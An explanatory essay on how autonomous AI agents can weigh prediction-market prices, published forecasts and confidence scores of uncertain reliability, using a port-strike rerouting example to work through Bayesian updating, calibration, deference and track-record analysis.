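# How autonomous agents should weigh market prices, forecasts and confidence scores of uncertain reliability

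## What is an external probability signal, and why can an agent not take it at face value?

An autonomous agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf without asking for approval at every step. It may book freight, trade shares or schedule repairs. Many of its choices depend on how likely some event is, and often someone else has already estimated that. An external probability signal ("signal" for short) is a probability, or a figure that people read as one, that the agent receives from outside instead of computing itself. The signal's source is whatever issues it. The agent's prior estimate is the probability it held before it saw the signal.

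An agent cannot tell from a probability alone how much evidence supports it. A figure of 35% looks the same whether it comes from a busy exchange, an analyst's newsletter or another AI model.

### How the numbers come about

A prediction market is an online exchange for contracts on whether an event will happen. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens before a set date and nothing otherwise, and a "No" contract pays the reverse. If "Yes" trades at 35 cents, a trader who thinks the event has an even chance can pay 35 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average. Such purchases push the price up, and traders who think the event unlikely push it down. People therefore read a price of 35 cents as a 35% probability. The Research Service says this reading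 depends on the market being liquid, meaning roughly that plenty of people are ready to trade.

That condition matters because a displayed probability can rest on very few offers or trades. On Polymarket, one of the best-known exchanges, the percentage shown is the midpoint between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest any seller will take, according to its documentation. With a buyer at 34 cents and a seller at 40, the page shows 37%, although it may not be possible to trade at 37. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, the page shows the price of the last trade instead. So a displayed 35% might be the price of one trade from last week, while the best current offers are 15 cents from a buyer and 50 from a seller. Two people are enough to set the first price in a new market. If one offers 60 cents for "Yes" and another offers 40 cents for "No", the two offers add up to a dollar, and the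 event's displayed probability becomes 60%.

A published forecast is a probability, such as 35%, that a person, a panel or a statistical model produces. Weather services often run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs that produce rain as the chance of rain. An analyst who gives a strike a 35% chance may have counted past disputes or relied on intuition. Nobody can profit directly by trading against the analyst's number, so it lacks the imperfect correction that trading gives a market price.

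With AI models, the phrase "confidence score" covers at least two things. One is a probability that a language model writes when a user asks for it, such as "35%". The other is a probability that an engineer measures, for instance by asking the model the same yes-or-no question twenty times and counting seven "yes" answers, or by reading off the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its next word. The measured figures describe the model's output. Only outcomes can show whether events that get a "yes" 35% of the time also happen 35% of the time. The same is true of a camera system at a port gate that gives "picket line" a score of 0.35.

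### How market odds reach AI systems

Until recently an agent had to look for market prices, but now it often encounters them in ordinary search results and news. Dunnette (2025), in *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more*, announced that users of Google's financial pages could ask a question such as what GDP growth would be and see current probabilities from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. A month later, Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) reported that CNN would carry Kalshi's data on its television and digital channels. In July 2026, Dina's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* described match odds that appeared in ChatGPT's search results with the label "Source: Kalshi" and no outbound link. The ChatGPT card shows the percentage but not the order book, so a human or machine reader cannot check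 from it whether the market is liquid enough to justify treating the percentage as a probability.

Other chatbots have similar access. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), two Princeton researchers, asked five of them, ten times each, for the odds in the Texas Senate race and a place to bet $100, and 48 of the 50 runs sent the user to a betting venue. They also report that several providers have built live market data into their systems, and that Kalshi and Polymarket have announced data partnerships with Google, Perplexity and Grok. The researchers requested odds and a venue, so the test is evidence that chatbots point users to these markets, but not of how much weight they give a price when they reason about something else.

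One product already lets a price trigger an action. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a brokerage, Public, whose customers tell an AI agent what strategy they want. The agent turns the request into fixed rules, which can send an alert when the odds change or buy or sell automatically. The customer must approve the rules before they run. Approval guards against trades the customer never intended, but it guards against a bad price only if the customer thought to write that protection into the rules.

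The supply of such prices has grown quickly. Exchanges overseen by the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. But sport reportedly accounts for more than 85% of Kalshi's trading volume. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as military strikes, epidemics and bank failures, with a median trading volume of $82,000. The essay names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries of the markets on the 2026 Iran war. A purchasing agent with a shipment at sea could benefit in a similar way.

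### The port-strike example

Suppose such an agent has a shipment bound for a port where the dockworkers' contract is about to expire. The agent can pay $40,000 to reroute the shipment through another port. If it does not, and the dockworkers strike, the firm loses $200,000. If rerouting avoids the loss entirely and nothing else is at stake, it is worth paying for when the probability of a strike exceeds 20%, because the expected loss is then more than $40,000.

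The base rate for a strike is 5% of comparable contract expiries. After reading the news about this dispute, the agent has a prior estimate of 10%. A prediction market prices the strike at 35 cents.

Probabilities can be awkward to compare directly, because a move from 1% to 6% is a much bigger change of mind than a move from 50% to 55%. Odds are easier to compare. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is also useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. An even chance has log-odds of zero, and anything less likely has negative log-odds.

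| | Probability of a strike | Odds | Log-odds | Expected loss without rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 | $10,000 |
| Agent's prior estimate | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | $20,000 |
| Break-even point | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | $40,000 |
| Market price | 35% | 7 to 13 | −0.62 | $70,000 |

If the agent goes by its own estimate, it leaves the shipment alone, because rerouting would cost $40,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. If it adopts the market price, it reroutes and expects to come out $30,000 ahead. The break-even point is almost exactly halfway between the two estimates in log-odds. The decision therefore depends on how much weight the agent gives the market, specifically whether it moves more or less than halfway toward the market price.

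### Calibrated and useless, or informative and wrong

To deserve trust, a source should be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often events happen. Of a hundred events that a calibrated source puts at 70%, about seventy happen. But a source can be calibrated and still not help the agent at all.

If five of a hundred past port contract expiries ended in a strike, a forecaster who published a 5% chance of a strike every time would be perfectly calibrated. But those forecasts would give no reason to treat one port differently from another. They would lack discrimination, which the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather-forecasting specialists, defines as predicting an outcome more often when it occurs than when it does not.

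A second forecaster published 80% on ten occasions and 35% on the other ninety. A strike followed four of the 80% forecasts and one of the 35% forecasts, or about 1% of them. Both figures were far too high, but the forecasts were still informative, because four of the five strikes fell in the small group given 80%.

The usual summary of a record is the Brier score, which the National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* defines as the mean square error of probability forecasts for events with two possible outcomes. A forecast of 35% scores 0.65² = 0.42 if the strike happens and 0.35² = 0.12 if it does not. The score for a record is the average, and lower is better. The first forecaster gets 0.048 and the second 0.153, so the one who knew nothing scores much better. This is partly because strikes are rare, and anyone who gives low probabilities for rare events will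 score well. For this sort of reason, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research separates accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to an unskilled reference such as the base rate.

The second forecaster can be recalibrated by reading each 80% as 40% and each 35% as 1%, to match what happened. This lowers the Brier score to 0.034, better than the first forecaster's. The gain on new cases would probably be smaller, because the correction is scored on the same hundred cases used to make it. No such correction exists for the first forecaster. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always fix reliability, their word for calibration, but cannot improve resolution, which is closely related to discrimination.

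The difference is larger in money than in the scores. Over all hundred expiries, the purchasing agent never reroutes if it uses the first forecaster, and it loses $200,000 five times, for a total of $1 million. With the second forecaster's corrected numbers, it reroutes ten times and is hit by one strike, for a total of $600,000. But if it takes the second forecaster's raw numbers at face value, every one of them is above 20%, so it reroutes a hundred times and spends $4 million, far more than if it had ignored this informative source and never rerouted.

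### What can go wrong with a 35%

Steady miscalibration of this kind is a bias, an error that goes in the same direction each time. A well-known candidate in markets is the favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of unlikely outcomes to be overpriced and likely ones underpriced. More trades or forecasts do not remove a bias, but a long enough record lets the agent correct for it.

Noise is different because it has no consistent direction. In a market with few traders, a single order can move the price when nothing has happened at the port. Some prices also have little money behind them. Asterisk reports that Kalshi's weekly COVID markets in 2021 averaged $8,000 each, and that a contract on German cases passing 35,000 in the last week of December stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, then paid out. One such case proves little, because three in a hundred events at 3% ought to happen,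 but the essay reports several big misses in this small group of markets.

A signal may also reflect evidence the agent has already counted. Suppose the agent's estimate is 10% rather than 5% because the union has voted to authorise a strike. If traders raised the price because of the same vote, part of the market's 35% reflects evidence the agent has already used. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability, allows it to count the vote only once. Double counting becomes easier when market odds are widely reported. According to Asterisk, people who see the odds in mainstream news benefit from them without visiting the exchange or even knowing what a prediction market is. An agent can likewise see the same price in a news story, a chatbot's summary and the market page, and mistake it for three separate signals.

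Any of those copies may also be stale. DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* reports that ChatGPT's cards differed from Kalshi's own prices by about one percentage point for two semi-finals, which suggests that the cards may not update in real time. A one-point difference would matter at 20%, though hardly at 35%. A copy that predates last night's breakthrough in the wage talks could be wrong by much more.

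A market's question may differ from the agent's in ways that are easy to overlook. The purchasing agent needs to know whether this port will be shut in the week its ship arrives, but the market may be on whether dockworkers will strike there at any time in the next ten weeks. If there would be only one strike, lasting a week and equally likely to fall in any of the ten, a 35% chance of a strike means a 3.5% chance of one in the agent's week. The price that seemed to favor rerouting is then a reason not to reroute. Real contracts have similar gaps. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) notes that Polymarket's monthly market on which company has the best AI model settles (is officially decided and paid out) on the score from a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous models. A firm choosing a model for its accounts department needs to know which one is best for that work, which is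 a different question.

Finally, somebody may want the number to be wrong. A trader can push a price directly or publish planted evidence, which is false material meant for other traders or forecasting models to take in. Alethea, a company that tracks such narratives commercially, argues that every open market shows which stories have money riding on them. Its examples are suggestive at best. In one, posts falsely alleging that the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy spiked in March 2026 together with the market's odds, but the company's quarterly results came out at the same time and could explain both. Alethea does not claim a causal link. Still, the motive is real. A carrier on the alternative route earns money whenever a shipper reroutes, and in a thin market it might cost very little to move a price from 15 cents to 35. That push is worth more to the carrier when more agents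 reroute automatically at 20 cents.

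## How far should one reported probability move an agent?

An agent can treat a reported probability as it would treat a reading from an instrument of unknown quality. The reading is data: on this day, this source published 35%. Bayes' rule then fixes the size of the update. The agent works out how likely the source was to publish that figure if a strike is coming, and how likely if none is, and multiplies its odds by the ratio:

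odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | strike) / P(report | no strike)

The vertical bar means "given", and the fraction is usually called the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the report shifts the agent's log-odds by the logarithm of the ratio.

A forecast can be higher than an agent's own estimate and still be a reason to lower that estimate. The forecaster discussed earlier published 80% ten times and 35% ninety times. The 35% forecasts came before one of the five strikes (20%) and 89 of the 95 expiries without a strike (94%). The ratio of these rates is about 0.21, so a 35% from this forecaster is evidence against a strike. An agent that puts the chance of a strike at 10%, based on separate evidence, should lower its estimate to about 2%.

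### Sources that name an answer

The derivation is shortest for a source that picks an answer and attaches no number. Suppose there are K possible answers. The source names the correct one with probability r, whichever it is, and spreads its errors evenly over the other K−1. If answer i is correct, the chance that the source names i is r. If some other answer is correct, the chance is (1−r)/(K−1). Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm gives the shift in the log-odds of i:

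shift = log(r/(1−r)) + log(K−1)

With four answers, a source that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises the answer it names from 25% to 70%. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its answer should stay at 25%. If the source is right only 10% of the time, the answer it names should fall from 25% to 10%. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) use the four-answer formula to evaluate language models that receive hints from a source of stated accuracy.

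The formula assumes that the source is equally accurate whether or not a strike follows, which matters a great deal when strikes are rare. If strikes occur 5% of the time, a source that always announces "no strike" is right 95% of the time. Putting r = 0.95 into the formula would give its announcement a likelihood ratio of 19, but the true ratio is 1 because the source makes the same announcement before a strike. For rare events, the agent needs two rates in place of r: how often the source warns before strikes, and how often it warns when none follows. If those are 80% and 10%, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the agent's probability of a strike from 10% to 47%.

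### Three ways to read the 35% price

To apply Bayes' rule directly to the port-strike market, the agent would have to know how often such markets show 35% when a strike follows and when none does, among disputes that look similar to the agent. Nobody has records that detailed, so the agent has to make assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on which ones it makes.

Suppose first that the market is calibrated for disputes of this kind, and that its traders have all the agent's evidence and perhaps more. Then the agent should adopt 35%. Its own 10% rests on less information, so averaging it in would make the estimate worse informed. Moving from 10% to 35% raises the odds from 1:9 to 7:13, which implies that the traders' extra evidence favours a strike by nearly 5 to 1. An agent that has read only the public news is often in this position, since traders can read the same news.

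Now suppose that the two have separate evidence. The traders know about the wage talks, say, and the agent has heard from its own haulier that the port's customers are moving their cargo. Both started from the 5% base rate, and the two bodies of evidence are independent given the outcome, meaning that once one knows whether a strike happens, neither helps to predict the other. The agent can then add the two log-odds, but each already contains the base rate, so it must subtract the base rate once:

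−2.197 − 0.619 − (−2.944) = 0.128

That is a probability of about 53%. It is higher than either estimate because both parties moved up from 5%, for different reasons.

This way of handling an expert comes from decision analysis. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) set out a Bayesian framework in which the decision maker first encodes what it knows about the expert, then updates on the expert's opinion. Its sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), proves that, for a continuous quantity and a single calibrated expert, the decision maker should multiply the expert's probabilities by its own and rescale the products to add up to one. The base rate matters when applying this rule to a yes-or-no event. For example, multiplying 10% by 35% and 90% by 65%, then rescaling, gives 5.6%, which is correct only if the expert started from an even chance.

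*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* identifies a more basic gap in the multiplicative rule, which gives the decision maker no way to express how much its own assessment and the expert's depend on each other. To work out that dependence, the decision maker has to assess the complicated likelihood function that the rule was meant to avoid.

In the port strike example, the agent and the market may share evidence beyond the base rate. The agent then subtracts the log-odds that follow from everything they share. If the shared evidence alone would justify 7%, the combined estimate is 44%. If it would justify 10%, the agent has nothing of its own to add, and the estimate is again 35%. So with a calibrated market and private evidence that points toward a strike, the estimate lies between 35% and 53%, and the agent reroutes in every case. Reassuring private evidence can change the decision.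 Suppose the public evidence justifies 20% and the agent is at 10% because it has seen a draft agreement that the traders have not. The combined estimate is then 19.3%, and the agent does not reroute.

Often the agent knows neither the overlap nor the market's reliability, and a common compromise is to move part of the way from the prior estimate to the signal. The weight on the signal is the fraction of that distance the agent moves, measured in log-odds. A weight of one half gives log-odds of −1.408, or about 19.7%, just under the break-even point of 20%. The decision flips at a weight of about 0.51. If the agent averages probabilities instead, an equal split gives 22.5% and the decision flips at a weight of 0.40. Two designers who tell their agents to "split the difference" would therefore get opposite decisions if one agent averaged log-odds and the other averaged probabilities. A weight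 of one half is a guess, because Bayes' rule does not make it the correct weight under ignorance.

| What the agent assumes | Calculation in log-odds | Estimate | Weight on the signal | Reroute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market is calibrated and has all the agent's evidence | market | 35% | 1 | Yes |
| Market is calibrated, evidence is independent, both began at 5% | market + agent − base rate | 53% | 1.47 | Yes |
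| Overlap and reliability unknown | half market + half agent | 19.7% | 0.5 | No |

The weight of 1.47 moves the agent's estimate past the signal. A rule that keeps the weight between 0 and 1 can't do this, so its estimate will be too moderate whenever the agent and the source have separate evidence that points the same way. When their separate evidence conflicts, the right weight can fall between 0 and 1, as in the draft agreement case, where it is about 0.49.

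### Correcting the number first

The first two rows of the table take it for granted that the market is calibrated. If its past prices show otherwise, the agent should recalibrate the price before combining it with anything. A simple way to do so is a straight line in log-odds:

logit p = a + b logit q

Here q is the published probability, p is the corrected one, and logit means log-odds. The constant a moves every forecast up or down. The slope b spreads forecasts out if it is above 1 and squeezes them together if it is below 1.

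The constant a and the slope have to be chosen together. With a at zero, a slope of one half pulls forecasts toward 50%, so it would turn the market's 35% into 42%. An agent that thinks the market overreacts probably wants to pull the price toward the 5% base rate instead. Keeping the same slope and setting a to −1.47, half the log-odds of the base rate, does this and gives 14%. If the traders have all the agent's evidence, the agent adopts the 14% and leaves the shipment alone. If its evidence is independent of theirs, combining the 14% with its own estimate of 10% gives 26%, and it reroutes the shipment.

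For the forecaster who published only 80% and 35%, the line that maps those figures to the observed frequencies of 40% and 1% has a constant of about −3.23 and a slope of about 2.04. The two figures were too high, and the slope is above 1 because they were also too close together. A line can always pass through two points, so this fit is not evidence of what a 60% from the same forecaster would mean. Estimating a and b properly requires a longer and more varied record.

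### When to defer outright

The advice to adopt 35% from a better-informed market applies a principle that philosophers have long debated. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls it Reflection and counts accounts by David Lewis and Haim Gaifman among its versions. Reflection requires the agent's probabilities, on the supposition that the expert's take certain values, to take the same values. In symbols, π(· | P = ρ) = ρ, where π is the agent's probabilities, P is the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ is one particular set of values.

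Reflection fails for experts who doubt their own standing, whom Dorst and colleagues call modest. Suppose the best-informed analyst on the docks is only 70% sure of being the best informed. If the agent assumes that this analyst's opinions are the expert opinions, then under that assumption it must be certain that they are. The analyst is not certain, so the agent cannot adopt all the analyst's opinions without contradicting itself.

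Under the popular repair, New Reflection, the agent adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that its original opinions are the expert ones. This removes the contradiction but still allows deference to some very bad experts. In one example, an agent gives 50% to each of two possibilities, A and B. The expert gives 80% to B if A is true, and 80% to A if B is true. In either case, the expert could work out which possibility is true if it learned that its own opinions were the expert ones. The agent therefore satisfies New Reflection, although anyone who let this expert place an even-money bet for them would lose every time.

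Dorst and colleagues propose a test in terms of decisions. An agent defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, it expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities settle it as by choosing for itself. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and prove that it is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E<sub>π</sub>(X | E(X) ≥ x) ≥ x

An agent trusts an expert about a quantity X if, supposing that the expert's estimate of X is at least x, the agent's own estimate is at least x too. This condition has to cover quantities, such as the payoff of a bet, because trusting the expert about the probabilities of events is not enough. In one counterexample, a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 in three possible situations. The agent trusts the expert about every event, and the expert would take the bet in all three situations, but the agent expects to lose 0.26 on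 it.

They also show that an agent has Total Trust in an expert if and only if it expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A better Brier score alone does not meet this standard. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) adds a direct proof of the equivalence for measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

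A source can deserve a purchasing agent's deference without being calibrated. For example, a market might show only two prices before port disputes, 35% and 4%, with strikes following 45% of the 35% prices and 2% of the 4% prices. These prices aren't extreme enough, but they err on the safe side of every threshold, and a firm that obeyed them would never do worse than one that ignored them. Dorst and colleagues note that an expert, even one without self-doubt, can pass their test but fail Reflection in this way once deference covers only certain questions.

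The forecaster with the inflated numbers fails the test, because every forecast was at least 35% and strikes followed only 5% of them. An agent making only one decision needs less than Total Trust. It only needs to know that a strike is more than 20% likely when the forecast is above 20%, and less than 20% likely when the forecast is below 20%.

If an agent defers to a source, it discards anything it knows that the source does not. The test compares the source only with the agent's own estimate, so a source can pass it and still be worse than the two combined.

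### When the agent does not know how good the source is

An agent that does not know how reliable its source is must use the same report to judge both the event and the source. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) gives a simple model in which a source is either reliable, meaning always correct, or unreliable, meaning no better than a randomiser. In the paper's worked example, an instrument with an even chance of being reliable reports whether a testable consequence of a hypothesis holds. That consequence is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%.

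Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe the version for a source that reports on the event itself. Let h be the agent's prior estimate of a strike, t its trust (the probability that the source is reliable), and g the chance that an unreliable source announces a strike anyway. After an announcement of a strike,

P(strike) = h[t + g(1−t)] / [ht + g(1−t)]

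P(reliable) = ht / [ht + g(1−t)]

If an agent thinks a strike is 10% likely and gives an unknown newsletter a 50% chance of being reliable, its response to a report depends on how each kind of newsletter behaves. In this example, a reliable newsletter is always right, and an unreliable one announces a strike half the time, whether or not one is coming. If the newsletter announces a strike, the agent's probability of a strike rises from 10% to 25%, and its trust in the newsletter falls from 50% to 17%. If the newsletter announces that there will be no strike, trust rises to 64%.

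The result depends heavily on g. If unreliable newsletters announce a strike only 5% of the time, the same announcement raises the probability of a strike to 70% and trust in the newsletter to 67%. An improbable claim lowers trust in a source only when an unreliable source would make that claim more often than the claim comes true.

The same reasoning applies to a market price. Suppose the market is either sound, in which case 35% is right, or so thin that its price carries no information, in which case the agent's 10% stands. The agent's estimate is then an average of 35% and 10%, weighted by the probability that the market is sound. This is a reason to average probabilities instead of log-odds. The break-even weight of 0.40 then means that the agent should reroute if it is more than 40% sure that the market is sound.

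But the price is also evidence about whether the market is sound. Suppose the agent first gave the market a 50% chance of being sound, and thinks that in a dispute like this one a sound market would show a price near 35% one time in ten and a thin market two times in ten. After seeing the price, it should lower that chance to one third. Its estimate of a strike is then 18.3%, so it leaves the shipment where it is. If it had kept the original 50%, its estimate would have been 22.5% and it would have rerouted the shipment.

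### Does this let an agent dismiss what it dislikes?

That last calculation may look suspicious, because the agent lowered its trust in a source for disagreeing with it and then carried on as before. An agent that treats every conflicting report this way might never learn anything.

The reliable-or-random model gives the agent less freedom. As long as trust is above zero, an announcement of a strike always makes a strike more probable, even when trust collapses. Discounting depends only on h, t and g, not on what the agent would like to be true. Someone could still choose a convenient g after seeing the report, so it is sensible for the agent to record its trust and its assumptions about bad sources beforehand.

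Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, attribute much of the remaining danger to forgetting how beliefs are linked. After a newsletter reports a strike, beliefs about the strike and the newsletter are linked because, if the strike is real, the newsletter is probably reliable. Full Bayesian updating keeps that link by storing a probability for each combination of strike or no strike with reliable or unreliable source, so the order of the reports makes no difference. They argue that people tend to store the two beliefs separately and forget the link, which causes small distortions that build up with each report.

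The distortion can be large. Suppose the newsletter investigates the dispute afresh on each of five days and announces a strike every time. If it were unreliable, each announcement would in effect be a coin toss. With the original figures of 10%, 50% and 50%, an agent that keeps the link between the two beliefs ends with a 79% probability of a strike and 76% trust in the newsletter, because an unreliable newsletter would be unlikely to announce a strike five times in a row. An agent that stores the beliefs separately ends with a 41% probability of a strike and 3% trust, because each warning lowers its trust and so makes it discount the next one more heavily.

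Forgetting can also make an agent gullible. In an example from Pilgrim and colleagues, Alice starts out neutral about vaccines, and her neighbour Bob tells her every week that they are dangerous. His first warning makes her slightly wary. The next matches her new view, so she trusts him more, and eventually she dismisses news reports that contradict him.

People can be excused for not tracking every link among their beliefs, since doing so for 300 yes-or-no beliefs would take 2<sup>300</sup> numbers. A software agent with one question and one source needs only four numbers, or it can keep the reports and recompute its estimate from the start.

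Remembering past reports does not help an agent against a source that is consistently wrong. Suppose a source either always tells the truth or always lies, and the agent is 80% sure that it is honest. If the agent initially gives a strike a 10% chance, the source's announcement of one raises that to 31%. Hearing the announcement a hundred more times leaves the probability at 31%, because a lying source would repeat it just as consistently.

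Merdes and colleagues tested how much agents gain by judging a source by its reports. Each simulated agent received ten reports from one source and updated its belief about an event after each one. Two of the agents also updated their trust in the source, which they stored separately from that belief. One of these used the reliable-or-random model, and the other used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson that also allows for liars. The third agent never revised its initial trust of about two thirds. The simulations covered sources from always wrong to always right and events from impossible to certain, with 1,000 runs for each combination. When the agents began by giving the event an even chance, all three were about equally accurate, and none coped with sources that were wrong more often than right.

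Giving the agents the true base rate helped the one that allowed for liars to recognise some of them. But when the event was very rare or very common, both agents that revised their trust relied so heavily on the base rate that they virtually ignored the reports. In those cases, when sources were highly reliable, the agent that allowed for liars did worse than the one whose trust never changed. This is a measurable form of the dismissal problem, and designers should worry about it for events such as a port strike with a base rate of 5%.

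*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes this expectation-based updating, in which the agent judges a source by how well its reports fit what the agent already believes, from outcome-based updating, in which the agent checks past reports against what happened. Expectation-based updating gained little in the simulations. A purchasing agent should therefore let a surprising price affect its trust in the market for the decision at hand, keeping its belief about the market's reliability linked to its belief about the outcome, but base its lasting view of the market on disputes whose outcomes it knows.

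## What can a track record tell an agent about a source?

An agent that keeps a log of settled disputes can use it to recalibrate a source. If strikes followed in 25% of the disputes where the market price was 35%, the agent can treat the next 35% price as a 25% probability and use that figure in the previous section's calculations. This works only if the record is long enough to give a reliable rate and the past disputes resemble the new one.

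### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score breaks down into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a published probability f. Let o be the share of events that happened in a group, and ō the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = average of (o − f)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

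where the averages run over forecasts, so a large group counts for more. The gap between o and f is calibration error. (Murphy's name for this term is "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad.) The gap between o and ō reflects discrimination, and it lowers the score. What remains, ō(1 − ō), depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can reduce it.

Suppose a newsletter has published ten strike forecasts:

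| Published | Forecasts | Strikes | Observed rate | (o − f)² | (o − ō)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Strikes followed 20% of the forecasts overall, so the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The newsletter's Brier score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.16, the same score as forecasting 20% every time. But the newsletter separates dangerous disputes from safe ones, so if the agent reads its 60% as 40% and its 20% as zero, the score falls to 0.12. Siegert shows that, in general, the calibration error is the amount by which recalibration on the same data improves the score, and the discrimination term is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts then beat the base rate.

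Conversely, a good total score does not prove good calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that an overconfident forecaster can score well by separating events from non-events (discrimination). Its probabilities would still mislead an agent that compares them with a break-even point such as 20%. A high discrimination score can also mislead, because it ignores direction. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a source that is wrong every time gets the highest possible score.

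The decomposition also overstates a source's discrimination when groups are small. If the newsletter had published ten different figures, each group would hold one forecast, and "recalibration" would change every figure to 0% or 100% to match what happened. Discrimination would look perfect, but the agent would have learned nothing about the next dispute.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose the market has priced strikes at 35% many times, and the agent suspects that the true rate after such prices is 25%. Over n settled cases, the observed share of strikes has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / n). The agent needs 4 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.1² = 91 cases for a ten-point gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

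If the true rate is 25%, the gap in a sample of 91 will still fall short of the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the agent needs about 174 cases, all with prices near 35%. Forecasts of 5% or 80% help only if the agent assumes errors at different levels are related, as in the straight-line recalibration in the previous section.

The number of cases needed to detect an error is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a five-point error takes 364 cases and a twenty-point error takes 23. The purchasing agent mainly needs to know whether strikes happen more than 20% of the time when the price is 35%, which takes about 40 cases. If ten labor disputes a year reach that price, collecting those cases would take about four years.

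Until then the agent has to lean on a guess, and the beta-binomial estimate is a standard way to combine a guess with a short record. The agent expresses its initial view of the source as imaginary cases, a with a strike and b without. (In technical terms, this is a beta distribution over the unknown rate.) After s strikes in n real cases, the estimate is

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

A cautious agent might start with 20 imaginary cases in which the event happened 3 times, so it reads a 35% price from an unfamiliar market as a 15% chance. It then updates that estimate as it observes real cases.

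| Strikes after a 35% price | Observed rate | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No record | – | 15% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 19% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 21% |
| 14 of 40 | 35% | 28% |
| 32 of 91 | 35% | 32% |

The number of imaginary cases matters as much as the 15%. Using 20 assumes that the true rate after a 35% price varies across comparable markets with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. An agent with records of many markets can measure that spread. If it is larger, the agent should use fewer imaginary cases, which gives a short record more weight.

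### What spoils a record

These calculations assume that the past cases are a fair sample, and often they are not. The oldest problem is that easy questions can inflate a track record. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that over 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts had been correct. That figure included every correct forecast of "no tornado", which is easy to get right because tornadoes are so rare.

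A Brier score can likewise depend more on the questions than on the source. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, put the same 40 questions from the prediction site Manifold to seven language models. Differences between questions explained 85% of the variation in the final Brier scores, while differences between models explained 0.5%. On two other sets of questions the models' share was higher, but never above 7.5%. The seven leading models may be close in ability, so a more mixed group of sources would probably differ more. Still, it is hard to learn anything by comparing the raw scores of two sources that answered different questions.

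An agent can adjust for question difficulty by subtracting a benchmark's score on the same questions from the source's score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by different people. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, estimates each question's difficulty from the scores of all the methods, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Under either approach, if lower scores are better, a newsletter that scores 0.18 where the benchmark scores 0.22 ranks above one that scores 0.06 where the benchmark scores 0.05.

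The base rate is often too weak a benchmark. Siegert recommends using the forecast one would rely on without the source. In an example with European summer temperatures, replacing the long-run average as the benchmark with a forecast based on the previous year's temperature cut the measured discrimination nearly in half. Without the price, the purchasing agent would rely on its own prior estimate, so it should record that estimate before looking at the price.

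Sources also choose their questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score on each question from each system's score, to correct for systems answering different questions. That doesn't help against an analyst who publishes forecasts of labor disputes only when a friend in the union has told her the result. Her record is genuine, but the agent can't use it to judge a forecast it commissions from her on another dispute. If the agent counts every skipped question as a tie with the benchmark, she at least can't earn a high average from a few picks. The agent should also save forecasts on the day they appear, in case the source later deletes the bad ones.

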